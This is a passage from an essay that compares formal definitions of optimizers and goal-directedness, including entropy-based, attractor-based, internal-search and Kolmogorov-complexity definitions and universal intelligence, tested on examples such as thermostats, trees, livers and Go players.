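| Deep space | 0 bits | 1 bit | +1 bit |

A better thermostat would not qualify either. If it held the ship at exactly 20 degrees, the entropy would stay at zero, but the second condition requires it to fall. The first condition would also fail, because a sensor cannot gain information about a temperature that was already certain. Under this definition, nothing can optimize a domain whose state is certain from the start.

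The same problem arises in a deep cellar that stays at 8 degrees all year. Heating it to 20 or 21 turns certainty into one bit of uncertainty, yet people do heat cellars, and they would say that the thermostat there does the same job as the one upstairs. More generally, if the unheated temperature has n equally likely values, all below 20, the heating removes log₂ n − 1 bits, which is positive only if n is at least three.

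By Yudkowsky's measure, the thermostat instead looks strongest in deep space. If the default is the unheated ship and temperatures are ranked by nearness to 20 degrees, a reading of 20 has no chance of occurring by default, so the score has no upper limit. The two measures disagree because Yudkowsky's depends on where outcomes fall in the ranking, while Bostock's depends on how widely they spread.

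### Accepting that the verdict changes

One response is to accept that a device may be an optimizer in one environment and not in another. Bostock compares such a device to a chess program, which observes a chessboard and steers toward positions that are good for it, but would not be an optimizer on a Go board.

The comparison is weaker than it looks. A chess program can't do at a Go board what it does at a chessboard, but the thermostat in deep space still keeps the air near 20 degrees, as it does at home. The only change is in how cold the air would get without heating. Bostock partly concedes this by remarking that the thermostat on the spaceship still seems to be doing something like optimizing.

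Other measures also give different results in different surroundings. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) score a device by how much better an observer predicts its actions by assuming it pursues a certain goal than by assuming it acts at random. Their example is a mouse that can run toward a piece of cheese or away from it. In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) consider the same mouse without the cheese. Every route is then equally good, and a mouse looking for cheese is indistinguishable from one wandering about. From this and other cases, they conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, and that a score reflects only how well a formal model fits the system.

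The missing cheese alone does not support so strong a conclusion. A person weighs less on the Moon than on Earth, but a scale measures the weight objectively in both places. Likewise, two observers who know the physics of the house and the spaceship can agree on both entropy calculations. Abel and colleagues argue for a different kind of relativity, in which a verdict on agency, the capacity to steer outcomes toward a goal, depends on the observer's choices. The observer decides where the thermostat ends and the room begins, which variables to treat as causes, which goals count as meaningful and which changes in behaviour count as adaptation. Bostock's definition also involves some of these choices, but moving the thermostat from the house to the spaceship changes none of them.

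If we accept the change of verdict, a score from one setting may be a poor guide to another. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge a version of this problem in their own measure. Two almost identical ways of acting can receive very different scores if a single difference in their opening moves leads them into different parts of the environment.

### Restricting the environments

Another response is to test a device only in its usual surroundings. Bostock leans toward this, observing that thermostats narrow the range of temperatures under general conditions and that people wouldn't use them otherwise.

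A similar difficulty arises for an influential theory that brains work to minimize surprise. Thornton, Friston and Clark discuss the objection that an animal built this way should find a dark, unchanging room and stay there, which animals do not do. The unheated spaceship is such a room, since its temperature is certain and no heating could make it more so. Among the concerns that the objection raises, *The Problems with Prediction* lists whether anyone can specify the niche that an animal's actions lead it to occupy so that the niche is not the dark room. A defender of Bostock's definition needs a similar specification for thermostats. "Places where people install thermostats" fails because it includes the cellar, and "places where a thermostat narrows the temperature" makes the second condition true by definition.

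A more promising repair is to average over places. Suppose an observer thinks the thermostat is equally likely to be in the house or in deep space. The temperature then has 3 bits of entropy without heating and about 1.34 with it, so the thermostat removes about 1.66 bits by bringing two very different places to much the same temperature. But if the observer is 90 percent sure that the thermostat is in deep space, it adds about 0.23 bits. The repair therefore makes the result depend on the observer's probabilities, which the original contrast between house and spaceship did not.

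### Giving up entropy as the test

In a post on the Alignment Forum, an AI safety research site, Daniel C objects to this dependence on an observer's probabilities, and argues that a system's physical capacity to do work should not change when the observer's beliefs change. Daniel C therefore replaces Shannon entropy with the Kolmogorov complexity of the system's actual state.

That removes the observer's probabilities, but the thermostat in deep space still doesn't count as an optimizer, because heating the ship lengthens the shortest description of its temperature log. If the ship is unheated, a short program can produce a log of 1,000 readings by printing the same number 1,000 times. If the ship is heated and the readings vary irregularly between 20 and 21, the program will usually need about 1,000 bits.

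A more radical change is to ask how the device would behave if its actions had different effects. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton et al., 2022) holds that a system is trying to influence a variable only if it would adapt its behaviour in that case. Suppose someone swaps the heater for a cooler. The thermostat will still switch it on whenever the room is cold, making the room colder. By this test the thermostat isn't trying to warm the room, although an engineer who notices the fault and rewires it is. The test gives the same result in the house and in deep space, but its drawback is that the thermostat doesn't count as an optimizer in either. Bostock's later measure keeps entropy but drops the comparison with a world in which the device is absent or does nothing.

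### How much of the world to include

All three conditions depend on what we choose to include in X. The thermostat narrows X if X is only the air in the living room, but the second law rules out narrowing X as a whole if it also includes the fuel, the exhaust gases and the outdoor air. Daniel C therefore treats optimization as something that can happen only to part of the world. The device can release the entropy removed from that part into its surroundings as waste heat, or store it in its own memory. It can also use information it already shares with that part, in which case entropy need not rise anywhere else.

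Bostock sees a different ambiguity. A device may observe things that it does not optimize, though it seems sensible to say that it cannot optimize something it has no information about, even indirectly. For example, a doctor might read people's genomes to make an inherited disease rarer, without trying to narrow the range of genomes. Bostock suggests that the definition may need two domains, the X that the device narrows and a larger domain Y that it observes.

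*Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model* (Conant and Ashby, 1970) shows why, using the example of how a cow keeps its blood at a steady temperature. A centre in the cow's brain responds to a fall in blood temperature by producing more heat, but the blood must cool first. The cow also senses cold air at its skin and starts to warm itself before its blood cools. If this worked perfectly, blood temperature would never vary, and a quantity that never varies has no mutual information with anything. With X as the blood temperature that actually occurs, the cow would fail Bostock's first condition because it regulates so well, though it passes easily with the cold air as Y.

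An ordinary room thermostat resembles the centre in the cow's brain. Conant and Ashby argue that a regulator that acts only after an error occurs can never reduce the entropy of the outcome to zero. The bit that the thermostat adds in deep space is an example of this leftover variation. The LessWrong post *a straightforward explanation of the good regulator theorem* also uses a thermostat as its standard example, but that thermostat measures random temperature fluctuations outside, as the cow's skin does.

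### Narrowing toward a bad result

Entropy does not depend on whether an outcome is good. A faulty air conditioner that checks the thermometer and cools the room until it reaches 8 degrees turns 16 possible temperatures into one. It removes all 4 bits of entropy, while the working thermostat removes only 2.46. A device that monitored a city and reliably reduced it to the same field of ash would remove even more.

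Conant and Ashby made the same choice decades before Bostock. They begin with a set of good outcomes. In their example of a hunter shooting at a pheasant, the good outcome is a hit. They then define successful regulation as making the entropy of the outcome as low as possible, partly because entropy can be calculated even when outcomes are categories rather than numbers, like the species of fish in a trawl. But by this measure, a hunter who always misses is a better regulator than one who hits nine birds in ten, because his outcomes have zero entropy and the other hunter's have about 0.47 bits.

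This may not be a fault if the definition only has to detect optimization, since the air conditioner plausibly is an optimizer, for cold. The definition works less well as a measure of strength, because it ranks the two hunters in the wrong order, and it cannot identify what a device is aiming at. MacDermott and colleagues' measure has a milder form of this problem, since a mouse that always runs away from the cheese scores as high as one that always runs toward it. They point out that a minus sign could mark any device that does worse than chance. Bostock's definition cannot use this remedy because it has no ranking of outcomes by which to judge a device worse than chance.

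The choice of X can reintroduce a ranking. Suppose X is the result of a fair coin that someone tosses after every miss but not after a hit. Given the result of a shot, the uncertainty about X is one bit for a miss and zero for a hit, so the hunter with the lowest average uncertainty is the one who hits most often. Entropy now ranks the hunters correctly, but only because whoever arranged the coin tosses had already decided that hits are better than misses.

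### Brains and reproductive success

Bostock thinks the definition helps to identify *mesa-optimizers*, Hubinger and colleagues' term for optimizers produced by another optimizer. The usual example is the human brain, a product of natural selection. Selection favours reproductive success, but Bostock argues that brains have little mutual information with it. They do have information about proxies, such as status, the frequency of orgasm and the number of children they seem to have, though even the last is not quite the same as reproductive success. Brains generally optimize for these proxies, so the definition gives them different goals from natural selection.

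This result is plausible, but under these conditions it holds only as a matter of degree. If status has anything to do with reproductive success, a brain that learns about status also learns a little about reproductive success, and the first condition requires only some increase. Similarly, a thermostat on the living-room wall has some information about the temperature in the bedroom, and may narrow it. To say that the thermostat optimizes the living room and not the bedroom, Bostock would need a threshold, or a rule that counts only the domain the device has most information about.

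### Watching the device at work

Bostock thinks the definition's biggest problem is that it requires observing the device in action. All three conditions compare ranges of possible states, so even a complete record of one evening would not show whether they hold. An observer also has to know what the thermostat would have done at other starting temperatures, and what the room would have done without it. Filan wanted a detector that could recognize an optimizer before anyone switched it on, which this definition cannot provide. Bostock suspects that such a detector would require an understanding of learning algorithms so fundamental that whoever had it could already build a general AI, so the warning would come too late.

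MacDermott and colleagues think that examining a system's internal workings could in principle reveal its goals in a way that holds up when its surroundings change, though in 2024 they considered behavioural tests more practical. Such tests can miss optimization. An inspector who watched the chess program only at the Go board would find none, even though the program would still play to win at the next chessboard.

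## Device and environment as one optimizing system

Bostock's definition requires an observer to mark off a device before any calculation, but Alex Flint's definition, in *The ground of optimization*, does not. Flint treats the thermostat, the heater and the air in the room as one system and looks at which states that system tends toward.

An optimizing system, in his sense, tends toward a small *target set* of states from any starting state in a larger set, its *basin of attraction*, even when something disturbs it on the way. For a heated room in winter, the target set might be the states with the air at 20 or 21 degrees. The basin would contain states with much colder or warmer air, provided the thermostat and heater work. If someone opens a window for ten minutes, the temperature falls and then recovers.

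Mathematicians who study *dynamical systems*, which are systems whose present state determines how they change, call such a target set an *attractor*, and Flint acknowledges that his concept is very close to theirs. One reader pointed out that the condition about disturbances is then redundant, because a disturbance only moves the system to another state. If that state is in the basin, the system will still head for the target set, and if it isn't, the definition doesn't cover it. The reader is right about the logic, but the condition has a practical use because it requires an observer to specify which disturbances the system can survive.

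### A program that recovers from interference

Flint's leading example is a short program that calculates the square root of two by looking for a number x that makes (x² − 2)² as small as possible. This expression is never negative, and it equals zero when x² is 2. The program starts with a guess of 1, calculates the slope of the expression at that point, and moves the guess downhill by a thousandth of the slope:

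new x = x − 0.001 × 4x(x² − 2).

The slope at 1 is −4, so the next guess is 1.004. The program repeats the step until the slope is almost zero. Programmers call this method *gradient descent*.

Now suppose someone interrupts the program and overwrites the current guess with 10. The slope there is 3,920, so the next guess is 6.08 and the one after that about 5.23. The guesses keep falling toward the square root of two, so the interference only delays the result. Flint observes that most software does not behave like this. Overwriting an important variable in a web server while it was handling a request would probably cause a crash or a wrong answer. A program that printed stored digits of the square root of two would give just as good a result and get the same score from Yudkowsky's formula, but it could not recover if someone overwrote the digits.

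The basin does not contain every number, although Flint allows any number as the starting guess. A start at −1 leads to minus the square root of two, whose square is also 2. A start at 100 gives a slope of nearly 4 million, which moves the next guess to about −3,899, and each correction after that overshoots further than the last. Flint also claims that the final answer will be identical to the last bit with or without the interference. When a reader questioned this, he conceded that most numerical methods are not so stable. In this program, guesses that rise toward the root stop slightly below it and guesses that fall toward it stop slightly above, so the answers can differ in about the ninth decimal place. The definition still applies if the target set is a tiny interval instead of a single number.

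A building site has the same structure on a larger scale. Flint imagines builders sealed in a chamber with materials, food, power and a blueprint. If an intruder knocks down some walls at night, the builders rebuild them the next day and the chamber still ends up with a house in it, unless the intruder also scrambles the builders' atoms.

### A ball, a robot and a tree

Flint describes optimizing systems along three dimensions. One is *robustness*, which is how many features of the state you can disturb, and how much you can disturb each, without changing where the system ends up. A ball in a valley rolls to the bottom from anywhere on the slopes, even if someone pushes it on the way. But a barrier across the slope will stop the ball, and reshaping it into a cube will keep it from rolling.

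If we add a robot whose goal is to get the ball to the bottom, it can lift the ball over the barrier, so Flint considers the new system more robust. He sees no sharp line between the weak optimization of the ball alone and the stronger optimization of the ball with the robot.

The robot also brings new weaknesses, since changing a single bit in its memory may disable it or reverse its goal. Reversal is more serious, because the robot may then carry the ball to the top, whereas a disabled robot leaves a ball that still rolls downhill unless something blocks it. So each system, with or without the robot, can withstand some disturbances that the other can't, and Flint gives no rule for weighing the gains against the losses. *Draft*, an unfinished LessWrong post about tools for measuring optimization, expresses doubt that any single measure of robustness would be intuitive. A shift in a particle's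 position and a change in its momentum have different units, so nobody can say directly which is larger. The post suggests taking a probability distribution over the states the system might be in and looking at the spread of results. This gives a definite number, but an observer must first supply the probabilities.

*Duality* is the degree to which one can separate the part that does the optimizing, which Flint calls the engine, from the part it optimizes. When a robot moves a vase, the robot is the engine. It can still succeed if someone moves the vase, but slight damage to the robot may make it fail.

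A tree has no separate engine of optimization. Flint considers a tree in a sealed region 100 metres on each side, with soil below and air above. The target set contains every state in which the tree is fully grown, however its branches are arranged. The tree keeps growing if someone cuts off a branch, and it may sprout a new trunk if someone cuts the old one at the base. Natural selection produced the tree but does not drive its growth from seed to full size. DNA is a better candidate for the engine, but changing a few copies makes little difference because every cell has its own, and DNA can do nothing without the rest of the cell and the water and energy that the whole tree gathers.

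Flint concludes that a tree is an optimizing system but not a goal-directed agent. One reader thought this did not follow, because trees grow branches toward light and roots toward water, and drop their leaves as the seasons change. They may be responding to their surroundings much as an agent would, even if no separate part of them is in charge. Another reader pointed out, and Flint agreed, that an engine's fragility is a poor sign that it is the optimizer. A well-built AI system would keep working after one of its servers failed, but it would still be the thing optimizing the rest of the world.

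His remaining dimension is *retargetability*, or whether a microscopic change can give the system a different target set without making it less robust. Changing a few memory cells can make the robot take the vase somewhere else, but no comparably small change makes a ball settle halfway up a valley. The tree is an intermediate case, because changing the shape of its leaves would require the same genetic change in all its cells at once. Flint thinks retargetability may point to something like the idea of an agent, though he gives no unit for the size of a change; later proposals use description length. A reader added that it is easier to retarget a system through its sensors than through the parts that carry out its decisions. Someone who wants a warmer room can turn up the dial, or make the thermostat's sensor read too low.

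### Billiard balls and a satellite

Flint gives two examples of systems that don't count as optimizing systems because they don't return to where they were heading after a disturbance. If someone moves one of the balls bouncing around a billiard table, all the balls will probably come to rest in different places than they otherwise would have. If someone nudges a satellite, it follows a new orbit and has no tendency to return to the old one.

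These verdicts depend on the choice of target set. A full description of the billiard table's state includes the balls' velocities as well as their positions, since both affect what happens next. States in which every ball is at rest are a tiny fraction of all possible states, and friction brings the balls to one of them even if someone keeps moving balls for a while. So the table, which fails when the target is an arrangement of balls, passes when the target is all the balls at rest, for much the same reason as the ball in the valley.

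A reader made a similar point about the satellite. Thin air slows a satellite in low orbit until it falls, so it tends toward being burnt wreckage on the Earth's surface. If the satellite has thrusters that correct its course, the system tends toward the chosen orbit instead. Air drag helps bring the system to the first target but is a disturbance that the thrusters overcome to reach the second. An observer therefore has to decide what belongs to the system and what counts as interference. Flint is inconsistent about this example. He first says that a satellite does not return to its orbit after a nudge, but later offers a satellite in orbit as an example of a system that settles into a repeating loop of target states, and such a system would return to its loop after a nudge.

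### The bottle cap and the liver again

Flint rules out the bottle cap because its target set is no smaller than its basin. The water stays in the bottle if it starts there, but a water molecule placed outside does not tend to go back in.

One reader complained that Flint had obtained this result by choosing a small basin, when an observer could equally start with all the states in which the water is either inside or outside. The reader then imagined a cap that lets water molecules in but not out. In a sealed room, stray molecules would eventually enter the bottle through this cap, so the bottle and room would be an optimizing system. This example helps Flint's case, because nobody has to choose the basin if it always means every state from which the system reaches the target. Under that definition, the bottle and room qualify as an optimizing system with the one-way cap because the molecules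 outside end up in the bottle, which does not happen with an ordinary cap.

Self-repair can also distinguish between two things that both look stable. *Optimization Concepts in the Game of Life* applies Flint's ideas to the Game of Life, a grid of live or dead cells in which a fixed rule determines each cell's next state from its eight neighbours. A square block of four live cells never changes if left undisturbed, much like a capped bottle. But if someone deletes one cell, the rule restores it at the next step, so the block can recover from at least one kind of damage.

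Another reader worried that Flint's condition excludes devices that only maintain things. Suppose an AI tries to keep a chess position undisturbed for as long as possible but stops trying once anyone disturbs it. If the state describes only the chess pieces, the basin and the target set are the same, as they are for the bottle. If the state also includes the people in the room, the AI may meet the condition. The system could start with someone's hand moving toward the board and reliably end with the hand withdrawn and the pieces untouched.

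A person trying to earn money can overcome many obstacles, so the person and the economy together form an optimizing system whose target is a high bank balance. The person's liver is necessary for this, but Flint thinks it is a mistake to ask whether the liver is doing the optimizing. He compares this to asking whether a planet or its star is doing the orbiting, or whether the fuel pump is what really moves a car.

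Filan replied that a liver is clearly an optimizer, since it performs its tasks reliably and helps keep the body stable, but that it doesn't optimize its owner's income. Flint's answer avoids the absurd claim that the liver optimizes income, but it also rules out the sensible claim that the liver helps optimize the body's stability, unless someone redraws the boundary around the liver and the blood and reapplies the definition.

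### Which states to count

In the discussion under his essay, Flint suggested measuring the degree of optimization by the size of the target set relative to the basin. A rock in a box in an otherwise empty universe then scores zero, because it stays in whatever state it starts in, which makes the target set and the basin equal. If the basin contains 16 equally weighted temperatures and the target set contains one, the basin is 16 times as large, or 4 bits on a logarithmic scale.

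A reader showed that someone could easily inflate this ratio by adding *dummy dimensions* to the description of the system. These are extra variables that always go to zero after one step. Ten of them with two values each would multiply the number of starting states by 1,024 and leave the number of target states unchanged, raising the room's score from 4 bits to 14 without improving its heating. Similarly, a program that repeatedly sets a number to zero appears stronger if the number has more digits.

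Flint offers a partial defence by insisting on describing the physical system, even when it is a computer solving an equation, so an observer may not add variables that exist only on paper. But somebody could fit the thermostat's case with ten real switches that spring back to "off" when released, and these would raise the score just as much. The reader suggested choosing the simplest adequate set of states and hoped for a guarantee, like the one for Kolmogorov complexity, that two observers' scores would never differ by more than a fixed amount, but suspected that no such guarantee exists.

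How strongly a metal bar optimizes also depends on which states are counted. A bar that is hot at one end and cold at the other evens out in temperature, and does so again if someone reheats one end. If an observer divides the bar into ten segments with 16 possible temperatures each, only 16 of the 16¹⁰ possible temperature profiles are uniform. On this count, the bar moves from a huge basin to a tiny target set and qualifies as a strong optimizing system. If the observer counts arrangements of atoms instead, the bar is a weak one, because nearly all arrangements with a given energy look uniform. Flint counts in this second way when he calls the universe an extremely weak optimizing system at best. The universe tends toward maximum disorder, but almost all its possible states are already close to that.

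Counting arrangements of atoms excludes the metal bar, but it may also exclude living things. Another reader imagined a mushroom growing from spores in a sealed container. Entropy rises as it grows, so the mushroom and its waste heat correspond to a larger set of atomic arrangements than the original soil and spores did. Flint's tree example has the same problem. He argues that states with a full-grown tree are a tiny fraction of all possible arrangements of the atoms, but his definition requires comparing them with the basin, which contains only states with a viable tree or seed.

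Flint recognizes the related problem that every sealed system eventually runs out of power and decays. He proposes either assuming an outside source of power or asking only where the system goes before a certain time. Neither proposal changes the count for the mushroom, whose entropy rises while it is still growing. The better answer is to count only the features that matter, such as the shape of the mushroom or the position of the ball, and to ignore the waste heat. Flint's introduction allows this, because he describes some part of the universe moving toward its target. But then the metal bar also qualifies if temperature is one of those features.

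Flint seems willing to accept such cases. When a reader asked about a large black hole in the middle of a galaxy, he agreed that it would make the galaxy an optimizing system, and said that his definition was not yet a good account of agency. Accepting these cases creates a problem for the thermostat in deep space. With the heating on, the ship returns to between 20 and 22 degrees after a disturbance, so Flint's definition, unlike Bostock's, classifies the thermostat the same way there as in the house. But the unheated ship also returns to 2.725 kelvin whenever somebody warms it, so it is an optimizing system with or without the thermostat, and switching the thermostat on only changes the target.

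### Solvers that answer in one step

Some optimization seems to have no path toward a target. A reader described a program that finds the lowest point of a function by algebra. For the function in Flint's example, it would set the slope 4x(x² − 2) equal to zero and get three solutions, 0 and ±√2. It would then compare the function's values, which are 4 at x = 0 and 0 at x = ±√2, and report ±√2. The program has no initial guess to improve. The reader found it suspicious that Flint's definition requires time, since the mathematical problem of finding a lowest point does not involve it.

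One possible reply is that the computer running the program does have a starting state and does change over time, ending with the answer in its output memory whatever that memory held at first. But almost any calculation would then qualify, including adding up a shopping bill, because it also overwrites its output memory with a fixed result. If the definition also requires recovery from interference during the calculation, neither the addition nor the algebraic solver qualifies, since changing a number halfway through would spoil either answer. Flint's definition therefore separates a solver from an adding machine only when the solver works by repeated correction.

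### Targets that seem natural

Another objection, raised by one reader, is that applying the definition mostly means judging whether the final states belong together in a target set, and that this judgement depends on what the observer has seen before. For example, "a house matching the blueprint" seems a natural class to people who have lived among houses. The reader added that this effect reinforces itself, because people who find a class natural build more things that aim at it, and these make the class seem natural to others.

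Requiring a system to recover from disturbance limits an observer's freedom to choose its target, but does not remove it. The exact places where some billiard balls come to rest can't count as a target, because the balls would stop somewhere else after a nudge. But they would still stop, so stillness meets the requirement, though few people would call it the table's goal.

Other readers wanted to replace the target set with a ranking of states. Someone who wants to travel as fast as possible has no target set, because they will try to go faster whatever their speed. Flint saw the appeal, but he feared that someone could then invent a ranking to make any system an optimizing system, which is the problem Hanson had raised for Yudkowsky. Requiring the ranking to have a short description seemed "quite dicey" to him. Above all, he wanted to keep the idea of a system that returns to its course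 after a disturbance.

### Which part gets the credit

Flint hoped to replace the question "Is this device an optimizer?" with a question about the whole system. One reader soon returned to the device, proposing that an object solves a task if adding it to an environment turns the whole into an optimizing system for that task. The reader noted that this includes accounting programs, which together with an accountant produce correct accounts. Flint welcomed the approach and added that the object should work in a reasonably broad range of environments.

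Dovetail has a similar test for regions of the state. If two states differ only in one region, and the system optimizes from one but not the other, this is good evidence that the optimization belongs to that region, which Dovetail would call an optimizer. In the heated room, changing the air temperature doesn't affect where the room ends up, but cutting a wire inside the thermostat does, so by this test the optimization belongs to the thermostat.

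*Draft* describes how to run such a test in the Game of Life. A *glider gun* is a pattern that keeps sending out small moving patterns called gliders. An experimenter could flip one cell at a time, run the grid for 1,000 steps and count the gliders. The cells whose flipping stops the production would mark the location of the optimizer. The post describes evolution as an optimizer that is not in any particular place, because if somebody destroyed all life in any one square mile of the Earth, life from elsewhere would eventually fill the gap.

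The test can miss an optimizer that has a backup. Suppose a room has two thermostats, each with a heater strong enough to warm it. Disabling either one leaves the room warm, so the test counts neither as an optimizer on its own, although the room goes cold if both fail. Filan doesn't count as one in his go game either, because if an incompetent player replaced him, the champion would take over. Dovetail concedes that its criterion may be insufficient for a related reason, since someone could construct a system that keeps optimizing when any one part changes but stops when two or more do.

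The test can also credit the wrong thing, such as blank cells far from a glider gun, because changing them could create a pattern that flies in and destroys the gun. *Draft* compares this to an asteroid, and treats the absence of asteroids as a condition for optimization, not as part of the optimizer. Flipping cells one at a time should avoid most such accidents, but the test would still credit a person's liver with optimizing their income, because a state with a healthy liver leads to a high bank balance and an otherwise identical state with a failed liver does not. In the same way, it would credit the room's gas pipe with optimizing the temperature.

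Retargetability distinguishes these cases. A small turn of the thermostat's dial changes the room's target from 20 degrees to 23, and the room then holds the new temperature as well as it held the old one. No small change to the gas pipe gives the room a new target temperature, and no small change to the liver makes its owner work just as hard to become poor. Yet somebody can also retarget the room by putting a warm lamp next to the thermostat's sensor. The heater then switches off early, and the rest of the room settles at a lower temperature. By this test, the lamp's position belongs to the optimizer as much as the dial does, although the lamp is part of the environment.

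Dovetail adds that a region may stop being an optimizer if somebody moves it or changes its surroundings. A disconnected thermostat in a drawer has the same parts as before, but altering them no longer affects the temperature of any room. Dovetail suggests measuring a region's robustness by how much change in its environment it can tolerate. A thermostat that works in a house, a cellar and a spaceship would then be more robust than one that works only in the house.

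## A property of the device itself

A disconnected thermostat in a drawer has the same parts as a working one on a wall, but Dovetail's test for regions gives different results for the two. Filan would prefer a definition that treats them alike. In a later review of his post about the bottle cap and the liver, he wrote that the post expresses a view that shapes his research, that "agency is a mechanical fact about the workings of a system". As far as he knew, nobody had yet found a definition that would let people check a mechanism for agency without running it.

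One reader argued that optimizers exist only in the minds of people who see human traits in things. Bubbles in a pan of boiling water rise toward lower pressure, grow, divide and vanish, which looks much like the life of a bacterium. The reader thought people see no agent in a bubble because they know the physics, and that they might stop seeing one in a worm if they knew enough about it. Filan replied with the example of UCB, an algorithm that chooses among options with unknown payoffs, such as slot machines. It adds a bonus to the average payoff of any option that has had few trials, then picks the option with the highest total. Filan fully understands UCB and can build it, but he still thinks it optimizes. His example shows that someone can understand a mechanism and still see it as an optimizer, but it leaves open which feature of the mechanism makes it one.

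### Search inside the device

Hubinger and colleagues define an optimizer as a device that searches internally through a set of possibilities, such as outputs, plans or strategies, for those that score high on an objective function it explicitly represents. A chess program qualifies if it lists the legal moves, looks ahead from each and plays the one with the best score. A thermostat has something like a goal in its dial setting, but it doesn't qualify because it compares one reading with one threshold and generates no alternatives. A network that sorts photographs generally doesn't qualify either, although training has optimized it to make few errors.

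This definition works well in cases that are difficult for the others. A liver does not count as an optimizer of income, because it does not search for ways to earn money. Filan at the go board is searching for winning moves whether or not a champion stands behind him, and Alice's objective is still to create paintings, whatever her button does. A planning program is as much an optimizer on a spaceship as in a house, and an inspector could in principle find its search routine before anyone ran it.

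Another argument for looking inside is practical. Suppose a team trains a program to find the door in a series of mazes, and every door is red. "Reach a door" and "reach something red" earn the same rewards, so watching the program in these mazes can't show which of the two it has learned. The difference appears only in a maze with blue doors and red objects that are not doors. If the program plans its route by an internal objective, that objective already determines where it will go in the new maze, so examining the program could reveal the difference before the test.

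The search definition also avoids Hanson's objection to Yudkowsky. Hubinger and colleagues accept that an objective can be invented to fit the behaviour of anything, even a brick, but nothing inside the brick represents that objective.

This definition has awkward consequences too. Suppose somebody runs a chess program on every possible position and stores its moves in a table. A device that looks up moves in the table will play the same games as the program, but it does not search, so by this definition it is not an optimizer. A defender of the definition can reply that the search took place earlier, when the program filled the table, much as the search for a good bottle cap took place in the designer's head. That reply is consistent, but the table is still as hard to beat as the program.

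On a strict reading, natural selection fails the definition because nothing in nature consults an explicit representation of reproductive fitness. Hubinger and colleagues nevertheless treat it as the optimizer that produced human brains, though they warn that the analogy will not survive intense scrutiny. They also concede in a footnote that they worry about systems that push the world toward a coherent but unsafe objective, and that search may be neither necessary nor sufficient for this.

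A reader of Filan's post suggested a looser mechanical test that would count the thermostat as an optimizer. The device must sense the state of some system, have at least two ways of acting on it, and connect the sensing to the acting in a way that tends to increase some objective. Like Bostock's conditions, this test excludes the bottle cap and does not count the liver as an optimizer of the bank balance. But whether the connection tends to increase an objective also depends on what the device is attached to, since the thermostat's wiring tends to warm a cold room only if it controls a heater.

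### A head start on other goals

A LessWrong post on how to define "optimizer" proposes a test that does not mention search. A device counts as an optimizer if, for a wide range of other functions, describing a change to the device is a much shorter way to specify a system that scores unusually highly on that function than describing such a system from scratch. The reasoning is that a program that emulated an optimizer would contain a general method and a goal, and somebody could replace the goal and keep the method. Flint's retargetability is similar, but he requires a physically tiny change, whereas this test allows a large change if its description is short.

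The test has a natural statement in terms of *conditional Kolmogorov complexity*. K(S|D) is the length of the shortest program that prints a full description of S when it receives a full description of D as input. The head start that a device D gives on a function f is then

saving(D, f) = min K(S) − min K(S|D),

where each minimum runs over all systems S that score unusually highly on f. D is an optimizer if the saving is large for a wide range of functions f.

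Suppose a practical design for a strong Go player takes 50,000 bits from scratch. The other figures in the table are also invented.

| Starting device | Bits to turn it into a strong Go player | Saving |
|---|---|---|
| Rock | 50,000 | 0 |
| Toaster | 49,900 | 100 |
| Chess program with stored moves only | 49,500 | 500 |
| Chess program with a general planner | 35,000 | 15,000 |
| Human | 500 | 49,500 |

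For the human, it is enough to describe the same person with an obsessive wish to master Go, and a similarly brief change would produce someone determined to grow roses or breed horses. The toaster is very good at making toast, but its springs and heating wires are of little use for most other purposes, and the rock is of no use at all. The post requires a concrete description of the new system to stop anyone from specifying a great optimizer as "this rock, except for being great at optimizing".

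A reader objected that the test picks out *general* optimizers. Some chess programs consist largely of rules of thumb about chess and perhaps an opening manual, and would be hard to convert to play draughts or Go. The post's author replied that conversion need not be easy as long as the old program helps. If the program contains a planning algorithm, somebody could discard the chess knowledge and goal and build the new system around the planner. The author accepted that there might be an optimization algorithm with no general use, but did not know how to construct one. The program in the third row might play chess better than the one in the fourth row and still fail the test, just as the giant table fails the search definition.

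Short optimizers also do badly. We can describe S by describing D and then the change, so apart from a small constant the saving can't exceed K(D), the complexity of the device itself. Flint's square-root program is only a few lines long, so it can shorten the description by at most about that much.

Taken strictly, Kolmogorov complexity creates a bigger problem than this, because it ignores running time. For any computable function, a short program can score every possible design up to some size and print the best. It needs only the function, the size limit and a few lines of code. The program prints a full, concrete design, but it has in effect carried out the instruction that the post was meant to ban. Because the rules of Go are short, describing a strong Go player from scratch would then take far fewer than 50,000 bits, and most of the human's large saving would disappear. Limiting the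 running time would restore the saving, but somebody would have to choose the limit.

### A textbook on the shelf

Suppose a textbook of algorithms contains complete code for gradient descent and several planners. Given the book, one can describe a good optimizer for almost any function by naming a page, stating the function and adding a computer to run the code. If describing the computer takes the same number of bits with or without the book, the book shortens the description by the full length of the code on that page. The book therefore passes the test, even though it does nothing itself.

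The phrase "scoring highly on *another* function" in the definition suggests that the device must already score highly on one. A good textbook meets that condition, since the same pages that produce the saving also make it score highly at teaching algorithms. Requiring the device to be running the algorithm already would exclude the book, but it would also exclude a planning program that nobody has started yet, which is exactly what Filan wants to detect. Conditional complexity measures what a description contains, so code counts the same whether it is printed in a book or stored on a disk.

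The phrase "scores highly" also presupposes an environment, because each function f has one built into it. A system can't score at chess without a board, rules and an opponent, or at keeping a room warm without a room. The word "unusually" requires a comparison with other systems, and "a wide range of functions" requires somebody to decide which functions matter. The definition treats the thermostat in the drawer and the one on the wall the same because it ignores the device's present surroundings, but it still depends on many imagined ones. The search definition avoids this because it refers to a score that the device computes for itself.

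### Averaging over every environment

If scores always bring in an environment, perhaps the fairest course is to bring in all of them. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, do this for intelligence, which they understand as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. The device and the environment take turns. The device sends an action, and the environment returns an observation and a reward, whose total over time never exceeds 1. Write π for the device's policy, the rule that gives its next action after any history, and V(π, μ) for the total reward it can expect in environment μ. Its universal intelligence is

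Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ),

where the sum runs over every environment μ that a program can compute and K(μ) is the complexity of that environment. An environment with a 10-bit description has a weight of 1/1,024, and each further bit halves the weight.

There are infinitely many environments, so equal weights are impossible. They would also be useless. For every environment that rewards the thermostat for heating a cold room, another punishes it, so with equal weights the thermostat would gain nothing overall by responding to the cold. Bruce Edmonds argued on similar grounds that the "No Free Lunch" theorem makes universal intelligence impossible. Legg and Hutter answered that the theorem does not apply because their weights are unequal.

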